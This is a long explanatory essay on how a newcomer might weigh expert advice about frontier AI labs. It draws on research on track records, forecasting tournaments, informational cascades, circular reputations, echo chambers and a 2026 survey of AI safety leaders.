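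An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman reports a 1999 comparison of published studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap could have arisen without anyone lying, since sponsorship may have affected how researchers read their results, and companies may also have paid mainly for studies of drugs that already looked promising.

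Lab employees have an interest in thinking well of their employer. But an organisation that raises money by warning about AI companies has an interest too, so the researcher can't just believe anyone who isn't paid by a lab. A bias shared by a whole field is even harder to detect. Goldman's example is a research community that overstates its findings to outsiders because it competes with other fields for funding. Similarly, an AI safety funder and an AI company could both gain if people believed that technical safety research was going well, and a newcomer who asked only those two would see no reason to doubt them.

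### The value of a track record

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. She can often check an expert's past answers, even if she couldn't have worked them out herself, because many answers become easy to check later. For example, only specialists can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. If someone has repeatedly given correct answers before other people could check them, a novice can infer that this person knows something special, even if she has no idea what it is. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor chooses an effective medicine from the tens of thousands available.

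A track record also depends less on people's opinions of the adviser than the other kinds of evidence do, but it has to be fairly long to be useful. Suppose the researcher thinks an adviser is right either 80 or 65 per cent of the time, and considers the two equally likely. She then finds ten unrelated yes-or-no predictions he made, eight of which came true. The better forecaster is only about 1.7 times as likely as the worse one to get that result, so her confidence that he is the better forecaster should rise from 50 per cent to about 63. If he had got 80 out of 100 right, the better forecaster would be more than 200 times as likely to get that result.

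Few people who advise on lab strategy have a record of anything like 100 predictions that a non-expert could check. A senior grantmaker may have made only a handful of large strategic decisions, such as whether to support a new lab, and may not have written down what he expected to happen. Even if he did, a non-expert couldn't easily score his predictions, because no event has settled whether supporting the lab was right.

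### Experience and feedback

When an adviser has no record to check, the researcher can ask whether the adviser's experience could have taught him good judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when experience does this. They had expected to disagree about many things but mostly agreed, although Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition worked and Kahneman had spent much of his showing how intuition fails.

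Klein studied commanders of firefighting crews, who usually thought of just one plan, imagined how it would play out and used it if it seemed to work. They drew on more than ten years of real and simulated fires. Other researchers in his tradition studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but the researchers found the signs they were using through detailed interviews. Some of these signs weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

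As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein also describe a 1970 study of 29 clinicians who diagnosed patients from personality tests. A formula that copied a clinician's way of weighing the test scores was almost always more accurate than the clinician, because it treated similar cases consistently.

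They concluded that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the expert must have had the chance to learn its regularities through practice with feedback. The expert's confidence is not a reliable guide. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in making decisions emerges only under certain conditions.

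Lab strategy meets neither condition. Fires follow much the same physics in every building, and a commander soon finds out whether his plan worked. But there have been only a few frontier labs, and their founders faced different technology, rivals and politics, so lessons from one may not apply to the next. Feedback takes years to arrive, and people disagree about what it means. If a lab publishes important safety research and releases a more powerful model in the same month, its supporters and critics can both feel vindicated. An adviser may therefore have thought about AI for twenty years and hardly ever have found out that he was wrong.

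Some parts of an insider's work provide this kind of practice. Someone who runs hundreds of experiments learns which ones are likely to succeed, and someone who has spent years at a lab may be good at predicting how its managers will respond to a complaint. This gives the researcher another reason to trust the lab's employee more about the safety team than about whether the company is good for the world.

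### What happened when people kept score

Politics is also irregular and slow to provide feedback. From the mid-1980s to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected and scored predictions from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. A typical question offered three possible futures, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same, and the experts gave each a probability. They made more than 80,000 of these estimates.

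In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that experts' forecasts were, on average, about as accurate as giving every outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple rules that projected recent trends forward. Experts were hardly more accurate in their own specialities than well-informed people from other fields. Those who explained most things with one big idea, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, did worse than those he called foxes, who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. Famous experts tended to be less accurate than lesser-known ones.

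These findings should make the researcher cautious about a well-known speaker with a single theory of how AI will go, but they don't show that bold predictions about AI are wrong. The rules that beat Tetlock's experts projected the recent trend, which in politics often means predicting little change. The recent trend in AI has been rapid improvement, so the same rules would have matched the forecasts of people who expected a lot more of it.

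Tetlock later co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting tournaments. They forecast alone, then debated in teams and tried to persuade one another. Karger and colleagues reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) that the median AI expert gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

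Nobody can check those answers yet, but the tournament also included questions about the next few years. In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. For the AI questions, it compared the groups by how much probability each had given to the actual outcomes.

| What happened by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
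|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best AI score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Across all the questions that had come due, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and how much long-run risk they expected. The results are a reason to trust the AI experts more than the superforecasters about the speed of progress, but they don't show which group's estimates of extinction risk are more accurate.

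The institute now also repeatedly surveys a panel of several hundred experts. In April and May 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In another 2026 report on the panel, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Anyone who uses the panel's benchmark forecasts should therefore adjust them upwards. It is less clear how far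 to move the 2050 date, because a system can do very well on benchmarks and still be worse than good professionals at much of their work.

People who expected much faster progress have made errors too. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and far surpass humans by the end of 2027. In early 2026 his group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and judged that most of their descriptive predictions were on course. They were grading their own work, and the scenario's most dramatic predictions could not yet be checked. But they had made predictions specific enough to grade, which most people who give advice about labs have not done.

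### Does being right about AI earn trust on strategy?

Some former sceptics now think this community has earned much more trust. One journalist left a 2015 effective altruism conference afraid that speculation about a technology that didn't exist would distract the movement from the world's poor. He has since written that he was obviously wrong. He had assumed that if AI were going to be so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now takes the community's strange-sounding predictions much more seriously, and points to two members whose forecasts for 2025 were very accurate, except that they underestimated how much money AI companies would make. He now works for Coefficient Giving, so he has an interest of his own.

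His argument relies partly on hindsight, since he picked the community after learning it had been right. Other groups with equally strange ideas about the future did badly, including one he mentions himself, the Extropians, who were technology enthusiasts in the 1990s.

Several readers accepted that the community had been right about AI progress but questioned whether its actions had helped. One doubted that safety work had reduced the risk much, because companies that want to sell reliable products would have done a lot of it anyway. Another thought that early safety advocates might have made the AI race start sooner, for instance by helping OpenAI get going. A defender listed organisations the movement had helped to build, including METR, MATS and government institutes that test AI models. A critic answered that these might reduce risk, but that the original doubt was about whether they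 had.

### Checking one person's record

Yudkowsky is an obvious person to check, because he helped to develop the main arguments about AI risk and many people give his opinion extra weight. In 2022 he wrote that humanity's death from AI was close to certain, which frightened many readers. Ben Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), responded by going through his earlier predictions. He concluded that people should defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He gave six reasons:

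- **Nanotechnology.** In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, would arrive by 2010. He expected it to wipe out humanity by default.
- **His own AI project.** In 2001 he apparently expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- **The path to powerful AI.** In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he expected a small group with little computing power to find a few deep insights and write an AI that would improve its own code and soon take over. Hanson put more emphasis on computing power and data, which turned out to be central.
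- **Early confidence in doom.** Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of catastrophe at around 50 per cent by the early 2010s. Garfinkel thinks his arguments at the time had important gaps and relied too much on a sudden leap in AI ability.
- **Arguments from rational choice.** In the mid-2010s he relied on theorems about how consistent decision-makers behave. Later critics argued that these imply little about real AI systems.
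- **Silence about the record.** As far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

Yudkowsky's predictions about nanotechnology and his own AI project plainly failed. The other items depend more on Garfinkel's opinion of the arguments, which a novice can't judge any better than Yudkowsky's. Some people with more expertise disputed Garfinkel's opinion, and after reading their comments he thought he might drop the item about rational choice.

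Garfinkel also called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He later explained that he had read many old papers and mailing lists, come to think that Yudkowsky's record was worse than its reputation, and used the first examples that came to mind. He accepted that he hadn't done enough to support his conclusion about how far to defer. A list of failures can't show how often someone is right, because six bad predictions would be a terrible record out of eight but an impressive one out of sixty.

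Garfinkel still believed that Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Some readers compared the nanotechnology prediction to a silly school essay, but Garfinkel pointed out that few people of that age found an organisation to stop a technology from killing everyone. The prediction also closely resembled what Yudkowsky now says about AI. Garfinkel didn't think that being early proves someone's judgement is reliable, since people can be early because they are more confident than the evidence allows.

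Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected strongly, arguing that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record and that most people with cleaner records have never made big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but said he would correct for that and still follow the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than almost anyone else's. His main evidence was that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's position over the previous decade. That evidence is weaker if many of them moved because they deferred to him, as Garfinkel suspected.

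Ngo also noticed a problem with scoring people on the probabilities they state. Someone who publishes an independent impression often looks more extreme than someone who publishes an all-things-considered view. If a community gives more weight to people who look moderate, it may defer to people who were themselves deferring to others.

Garfinkel replied that a person can be unusually original without giving probabilities that others should adopt. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed why the probabilities matter with an example. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 99.99 per cent, work to prevent other extinction threats is useful in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is 50 per cent, that work is useful in half of them. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95 per cent, but even then the work would be useful in only one future in 20. A funder choosing between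 AI safety and preventing pandemics therefore needs to know more than the general direction of someone's views.

Ngo answered that people shouldn't take one number from an expert and ignore the rest of the expert's views. The funder would also need to know how much Yudkowsky thinks money can still do about AI, which Ngo believed was very little. Ngo would treat each expert's outlook as a whole and give it some influence over the decisions that matter most under that outlook. Shah thought this was a reasonable way to defer, but pointed out that the amount of influence still matters a great deal. Someone has to decide whether to spend 10 or 20 per cent of the money according to Yudkowsky's outlook, and evidence like Garfinkel's bears on that choice.

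### Forecasting progress and judging a strategy

Ngo then suggested that people should judge advisers by how well their past advice would have worked out. He imagined a futurist who correctly predicts that computing power will drive AI progress but believes that individuals can't change anything. Such a person could be an excellent forecaster yet have no idea what anyone should do. Shah agreed that the quality of past advice would be a better guide than the accuracy of past beliefs, but thought it extremely hard to measure.

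The difficulty is that a forecast of AI progress concerns something people can observe, such as a score on a test by a certain date, whereas the effect of a strategy is a difference between two worlds:

effect of the lab = risk in the world with the lab − risk in the world without it

Nobody can observe what the world would be like without the lab. Nobody can directly observe how risky the world is with it either, because a catastrophe that hasn't happened may have been very unlikely or only narrowly avoided.

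People can sometimes estimate a difference like this by comparing many similar cases. Medical researchers give a drug to some patients and not to others. Kahneman and Klein describe firefighters who say that a fire wouldn't have spread so far under a different commander, and who can say so with some confidence because they have seen many fires under many commanders. There are too few frontier labs for such a comparison, and the labs also react to one another. If one company releases a model early, its rivals may hurry, so you can't learn from them what would have happened without the early release.

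A good record of predicting AI progress can't settle who is right about AI labs. Yudkowsky and the founders of Anthropic all expected AI to become extremely powerful when most people didn't, yet they disagree about whether anyone should be building it. Because both sides made this prediction, its success is almost no evidence about which side is right. It does count against people who advised ignoring AI because it would never amount to much, since their advice depended on a forecast that failed.

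The researcher can learn a little more about her advisers' judgement by asking them for predictions that follow from their views of the lab. If the grantmaker believes that the lab makes its rivals more careful, he should be able to say which rival will adopt which safeguard, and by when. Several correct predictions would suggest that he understands how the companies influence one another. But he would still have to guess how much the lab's own models had sped up the race, and she couldn't check that guess.

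## How can a reputation come to rest on itself?

The researcher with the job offer can't check most of what the grantmaker believes about labs, so she will probably ask other people what they think of him. If they all speak well of him, that is some evidence that his judgement is good, but its strength depends on how each of them formed that opinion. A reputation is circular when it rests on endorsements from people whose own reputations rest on endorsements from the same group. Even if everyone in the group is honest and careful, a circular reputation may provide almost no evidence about whether any of them has good judgement.

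### Hearing one opinion five times

Suppose the researcher thinks the grantmaker's judgement about labs is equally likely to be good or poor. She asks five people, and all praise him. People like these praise 80 per cent of advisers who have good judgement and 40 per cent of those who don't, so each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2. If all five formed their opinions separately, she can multiply the ratios.

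odds = 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

Odds of 32 to 1 make the researcher 97 per cent confident in him. But suppose only the first person has ever worked with him, and the other four are repeating what she told them. They would have repeated her praise whether or not his judgement was good, so each of their endorsements has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds are then 2 to 1, and the researcher should be 67 per cent confident.

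She can't easily tell which case she is in, because "he's very sensible about labs" sounds the same from someone who watched him turn down bad grants as from someone who heard it at a party. *The wisdom_of_crowds* (Klein, Cheong and colleagues, 2022) points out that people often pass on information without saying where they got it. Gossip seems more reliable when you hear it from two people, but it isn't if both heard it from the same person.

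Most real cases fall in between. Suppose each of the other four had an even chance of repeating the first person's praise, and otherwise formed their own opinion. Each would then praise him 90 per cent of the time if his judgement is good and 70 per cent of the time if it is poor, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Together, the five endorsements would justify 85 per cent confidence in his judgement.

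Criticism keeps its full weight as evidence here, because nobody can have copied it from someone who praised him. If a sixth person of the same kind tells the researcher that his judgement is poor, the likelihood ratio is 20/60, or a third. That is enough to cancel all four partly copied endorsements, and her confidence should fall to about 65 per cent.

Klein and colleagues built software to measure how independent a person's sources are, using a method that Emily Sullivan and others had devised. The method finds sources who are far apart in the network, ignoring links that run through the person herself. If she has k sources and every pair is at least m steps apart, she scores m × k, with m and k each capped at 5. If the researcher's three advisers all talk to one another, they are one step apart and she scores 3. If news had to pass through two other people to get from any adviser to another,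 she would score 9, the minimum Sullivan's group suggested for a secure position.

The software's developers ran it on 16,249 Twitter accounts that had discussed the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests. Among activists, centre-left Democrats and Republicans, more than half the accounts tended to score below 10 out of 25. The developers admit that multiplying the two numbers is an arbitrary choice. Distance is also only a rough guide to independence, since strangers may have read the same essay and colleagues may have studied a lab's record separately. Still, a newcomer who gets all her advice from people who share one Bay Area office would score very low.

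### How careful people end up copying

In the example above, four people had nothing to add. But people may also copy others when they have good evidence of their own, and each of them can be acting rationally. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this happens in an informational cascade, where people copy earlier choices and stop adding their own evidence.

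Suppose several funders decide, one after another, whether to back a new adviser. His judgement is equally likely to be good or poor. Each funder has private evidence about him that is correct 70 per cent of the time. Each can also see what earlier funders decided, but not why.

The first funder follows her own evidence, so everyone can infer it from her decision. If the second funder's evidence agrees with her decision, he makes the same one. If it conflicts, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.

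Now suppose both of them backed the adviser, but the third funder's own evidence is unfavourable. The first two would both have backed him 59.5 per cent of the time if his judgement is good and 19.5 per cent of the time if it is poor, a ratio of about 3 to 1 in his favour. Her own evidence counts 7 to 3 against him. Together these give odds of about 1.3 to 1, or a 57 per cent chance, that his judgement is good, so she should back him too. She would have backed him whatever her evidence was, so the fourth funder learns nothing from her decision and is in the same position as she was, as is everyone after him.

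If the first two funders disagree, the third is back where the first one started. Sooner or later, two in a row will agree and start a cascade. If each funder's own evidence is right with probability p, the chance that the cascade settles on the right answer is:

P(right) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

When p is 0.7, about 75 per cent of sequences settle on the right answer, and the rest settle on the wrong one and stay there.

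| Accuracy of each person's own evidence | Chance of being wrong alone | Chance that the cascade is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% |

Copying helps a little at every level of accuracy, which is why people do it. But if the funders had shared their evidence, the majority view of 100 of them would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. An outsider who sees the first thousand funders all back the adviser should be 75 per cent confident in him, the same as after seeing the first two.

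The outcome also depends on who decides first. If the first two funders have favourable evidence and the next two don't, all four back the adviser. If the same four decide in the opposite order, they all reject him.

A slightly better-informed leader can make things worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such a person a fashion leader. If the first funder's evidence is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's is right 70 per cent, every later funder should follow her, even when their own evidence disagrees. The community then relies on one person's evidence and is wrong 29 per cent of the time instead of 25. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), describes an old way of avoiding this. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, and some courts, including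 those of the US Navy, do something similar today. In AI safety, a large funder's decision often comes early and everybody hears about it.

A little overconfidence can help. When the second funder's evidence conflicts with the first funder's decision, later funders learn more from him if he always acts on his own evidence instead of tossing a coin. If each funder's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, this lowers the chance of a wrong cascade from 25 per cent to about 19 per cent.

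In the 1990s the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in a laboratory. Volunteers each privately saw a ball drawn from a hidden urn, then took turns publicly guessing which of two urns it was. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the theory predicted them, and some settled on the wrong urn. People with more at stake also follow each other into mistakes. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices over their own evidence. They also report that patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue did.

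Unlike people in the model, people in AI safety talk to each other and often give reasons. Someone who explains her doubts shares her evidence even if she then goes along with the majority. Cascades also depend on people having only a few options. If each funder announced an exact probability, later funders could work out the evidence behind it. But many decisions that make a reputation are yes or no, such as whether to invite someone to a meeting or fund their organisation, and the people who make them seldom publish their reasons.

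The theory also implies that reputations formed this way should be fragile. Because a cascade rests on the evidence of about two people, a small amount of public information can overturn it, however many have joined. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that if each person's evidence is right 75 per cent of the time and there is no public information, 81 per cent of groups are following the right answer by the thousandth person. This rises to 86 per cent if an average of one piece of public evidence comes out along the way, and to 98 per cent with an average of ten.

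An insider's reputation may be sturdier than the model implies, because the model leaves out any penalty for disagreeing. When people conform to avoid penalties or to fit in, according to the paper, the conformity gets stronger as more people join. Someone who doubts an adviser but depends on him for grants has a reason to stay quiet that is unrelated to the evidence. Public evidence about an adviser's judgement on lab strategy is also scarce, so the small surprise that would correct a mistaken opinion of him may never come.

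### A closed circle of trust

In a cascade, influence runs from earlier people to later ones, but in a real community it also runs in circles. For example, a grantmaker might think highly of a lab's researcher, who thinks highly of the head of a nonprofit, who thinks highly of the grantmaker.

You can represent this with a table, or matrix, of trust. Each person has one unit of trust and divides it among the others. Suppose A, B and C trust only one another, equally. D and E each give half of their trust to A and the other half to each other.

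| Who gives trust | to A | to B | to C | to D | to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| E | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

It seems sensible that trust from a respected person should count for more than trust from someone whom nobody respects. A person's weight is therefore the sum of what each other person gives them, multiplied by the giver's own weight:

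weight of j = sum over every i of (weight of i × share of i's trust given to j)

The definition is circular, but you can calculate the weights by starting with equal ones and applying the rule repeatedly. Everyone starts with 0.2. After one round, A has 0.4, B and C have 0.2 each, and D and E have 0.1 each. D and E receive trust only from each other, and each passes only half of their weight to the other, so their weights halve every round. After ten rounds they have about 0.0002 each. A, B and C end up with a third each, and D and E with nothing.

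This calculation doesn't take anyone's accuracy into account. A, B and C get a third each whether they are the three best judges of AI strategy in the world or the three worst, so someone who sees only the final weights can't tell which they are.

The same table shows how opinions spread. In the statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, people repeatedly replace their opinion with an average of other people's, weighted by trust. Suppose A, B and C each think there is a 90 per cent chance that a lab does good, and D and E each put it at 20 per cent. D and E move to 55 per cent after one round and 72.5 per cent after two, and they keep moving towards 90. A, B and C never move because they don't listen to D or E. Eventually, a visitor who asks all five will hear the same answer from each.

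Computer scientists met this problem when they tried to identify reliable members of a file-sharing network. EigenTrust, a 2003 method, weights each member's ratings by their own standing, which lets a group of cheats raise their scores by rating each other highly. The method therefore reserves a share of trust for a few members chosen in advance. "Eigenmorality", a later essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, applies the same mathematics to ethics, defining a moral person, roughly, as someone who cooperates with other moral people.

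Reserving some trust for an outsider has a large effect on the five-person group. Suppose 20 per cent of all trust goes to D in every round, perhaps because D has a record of accurate predictions, and the rest moves as before.

| Person | Weight with no anchor | Weight with 20% of trust sent to D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| D | 0 | 0.24 |
| E | 0 | 0.10 |

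D rises from 0 to 0.24. E also gains, because D trusts E. A, B and C together still have two-thirds of the weight, because D and E continue to give half their trust to A.

The result depends on how the group chooses the anchor. If it sends the 20 per cent to A, then D and E stay at zero and A's weight rises from 0.33 to 0.43. A community that asks its most trusted members to name an independent reviewer may well do this. D could also be a bad anchor, because D would get 0.24 even if D knew nothing. The group therefore needs some reason for choosing D that doesn't come from anybody's reputation.

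Few real groups are completely closed, but placing a little trust in outsiders changes the result only slightly. If A gave D a tenth of her trust and kept the rest for B and C, D would end up with about 4 per cent of the weight and E with about 2.

In medicine, patients' recoveries act as an anchor that no group of friends controls. Lab strategy has few anchors of this kind.

### Using your own judgement to find better judgement

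She might try to break the circle by ignoring reputations and judging the advisers herself. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, explains why this can fail. A non-expert can test an expert in some fields, for example by asking someone who claims to be good at throwing axes to hit a target. But in a field such as number theory, a beginner can't tell a good proof from nonsense.

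A field with no such test may still be linked to a field that has one. Hardly anyone can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has neither a test nor a link of this kind. In such a field, people can recognise skill in others only if they have it themselves. His most likely examples are morality and art.

Michael Cholbi argued that moral experts are no help, because anyone able to identify one is already an expert and doesn't need the advice. Nguyen replies that most people who ask for advice are partly expert already. If a friend reaches the same moral conclusions as you, but in minutes instead of weeks, you may sensibly follow that friend in an emergency. You can even have good reason to think an academic adviser knows more than you do, if the adviser keeps producing new arguments against your considered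 views and you keep deciding on reflection that the new arguments are better.

But all of these methods use the person's own judgement, so they work only if that judgement is reasonably good to begin with. If it is badly wrong, the person will choose bad advisers, who will confirm the original mistakes and add to them. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. The danger arises when three conditions hold:

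- A person relies on other experts to check their own views.
- They use those same views and abilities to decide who the experts are.
- Nothing independent of their abilities would reveal that they, or the experts, had gone wrong.

A simple calculation gives the turning point if we assume that the researcher can judge advisers only by how often they agree with her on yes-or-no questions, and that her mistakes are unrelated to theirs.

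| How often the adviser is right | Agreement if she is right 80% of the time | Agreement if she is right 50% of the time | Agreement if she is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 50% | 42% |
| 60% | 56% | 50% | 48% |
| 30% | 38% | 50% | 54% |

If someone judges advisers by how often they agree with her, her choice depends on how often she is right herself. If she is usually right, the best adviser agrees with her most, and she chooses correctly. If she is right half the time, she can't learn from agreement which adviser is better. If she is usually wrong, the worst adviser agrees with her most, and the more carefully she compares them, the more likely she is to choose him.

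She can go wrong even if her own judgement is fairly good, because people's mistakes are often related. Suppose she is right 70 per cent of the time, and she and one of her advisers agree about everything because they learned their views from the same essays. An independent adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time would agree with her on only 66 per cent of questions, so she would prefer the adviser who shares her mistakes.

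Nobody in these examples is lazy or dishonest. Nguyen contrasts his runaway echo chambers with those Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella found around the American broadcasters Rush Limbaugh and Fox News, where hosts deliberately taught listeners to distrust other media. Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* also distinguishes echo chambers in this social sense, where members actively discredit outside voices, from epistemic bubbles, where outside voices are missing, perhaps by accident. A newcomer to AI safety who has never met a serious critic of the field is in a bubble. If her friends have taught her that critics haven't understood the arguments, she is closer to being in an echo chamber, and meeting a critic will help her less.

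Lab strategy isn't a perfect cognitive island, because it is linked to machine-learning research and forecasts of AI progress, which outsiders can partly check. But those checks rarely show who is right about strategy. Nguyen calls such cases cognitive swamps, and his example is high finance before the mortgage crash. Outsiders couldn't tell that the experts were wrong until the losses appeared.

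As a result, a panel of experts is unlikely to settle the dispute about labs. Sarah McGrath made the same point about morality, which has no equivalent of an eye exam to show whose moral judgement is good. People who think building frontier models is reckless will count an adviser's decision to join a lab as evidence of poor judgement, while supporters will count it as evidence of good judgement. Each side can then choose its experts in good faith and find that they agree with it.

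Listening to everyone equally doesn't solve the problem either. Bert Baumgaertner modelled this on a computer, and Nguyen reports that it led people towards the truth only if confident people were also more likely to be right. Otherwise it spread whatever beliefs were most entrenched. Nguyen concludes that runaway echo chambers are inevitable on a true cognitive island. In a swamp, people can do better if they look for the few questions whose answers can be checked against the world.

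### The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in work on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed the people about to attend. They published answers from the 59 who agreed to share them.

The median respondent saw a 25 per cent chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. The mean was 34 per cent, and individual answers ran from 5 to 95. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave it an even chance of existing by 2033, and 73 per cent of respondents put the even-chance date at 2035 or earlier.

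The respondents agreed most about where the community should put more effort. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting power. It averaged +0.78 on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Work on preventing AI itself from taking over averaged −0.14, because respondents who expected AGI after 2032 wanted less of it. When asked to name up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

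One critic objected that the event had helped to produce its own consensus. The organisers had invited people partly because they already shared certain ideas, then given them a reading list that included memos by some of the most central people in that group. Several of the memos argued for more work on human takeover. The organisers then polled the attendees and presented the results as what leaders in the field agreed on. The critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30 per cent of thinking on AI safety and threats to humanity's survival.

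One of the organisers accepted part of this. The event did select for people worried about such threats, its agenda included talks on human takeover, and some attendees answered the survey after reading the memos. But the organisers highlighted particular memos only at the start, and soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks from AI that does what its owners want got many votes, while some of the highlighted memos got fewer. The organiser also thought that many attendees had considered these questions long before, and that many had probably answered before reading the memos, though the full data weren't available. The organiser was struck most by how widely the leaders' views varied in the survey.

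This reply deals fairly well with the reading list but not with the invitations. Votes show which memos the attendees liked, and people chosen partly for their views will tend to like memos that express those views. Although the attendees had thought about the subject beforehand, their opinions aren't independent if they talked to the same colleagues and read the same essays. The organisers could test the effect of the reading list by comparing people who answered before the memos appeared with people who answered afterwards, but the survey couldn't show what the people they didn't invite would have said.

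Related opinions can make a survey much less informative than its size suggests. If every pair of respondents' errors has a correlation of r, the average of n estimates is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 59 respondents, the effective number is about 3 if the correlation is 0.3 and about 9 if it is 0.1. Nobody has measured the correlation for this group, but it probably isn't near zero among people who attend the same meetings and read the same memos.

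Another commenter thought the organiser had missed the point about invitations. Several groups worry about AI catastrophe without sharing the attendees' outlook, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study how many AI systems and institutions interact, people around Anthropic, and people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The commenter suggested checking whether the organisers had invited each group's sharpest critics of the consensus, and guessed that the result would be middling. An attendee said that about two and a half of the five groups were decently represented.

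The respondents probably weren't just repeating their leaders' opinions, because their estimates ranged from 5 to 95 per cent and they disagreed about how much to spend on the danger for which the field is best known. It's less clear that they reached their agreement about human takeover independently, because it matches what the organisers' reading list recommended. The researcher could use the survey to learn what influential people in the field think, but she shouldn't count 43 people's agreement on a goal as 43 independent reasons to pursue it.

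### Who becomes an expert on AI risk

The summit's invitations were the last of several filters. People who find AI risk implausible seldom spend years studying it, so few of them become experts who might be invited. Communities sometimes add another filter by preferring people they consider "value-aligned", meaning people who seem to share the community's goals.

Suppose 1,000 capable people hear the arguments that AI could destroy humanity, and 200 find them convincing. A quarter of those 200 go to work in the field, along with one in 80 of the other 800. The field then has 60 members, and 50 of them, or 83 per cent, believe the arguments, compared with 20 per cent of everyone who heard them. If 600 of the 1,000 had been convinced, 97 per cent of the field would be believers. A visitor would find overwhelming agreement in both cases, and could easily miss that in the first case most of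 the people who heard the arguments had rejected them.

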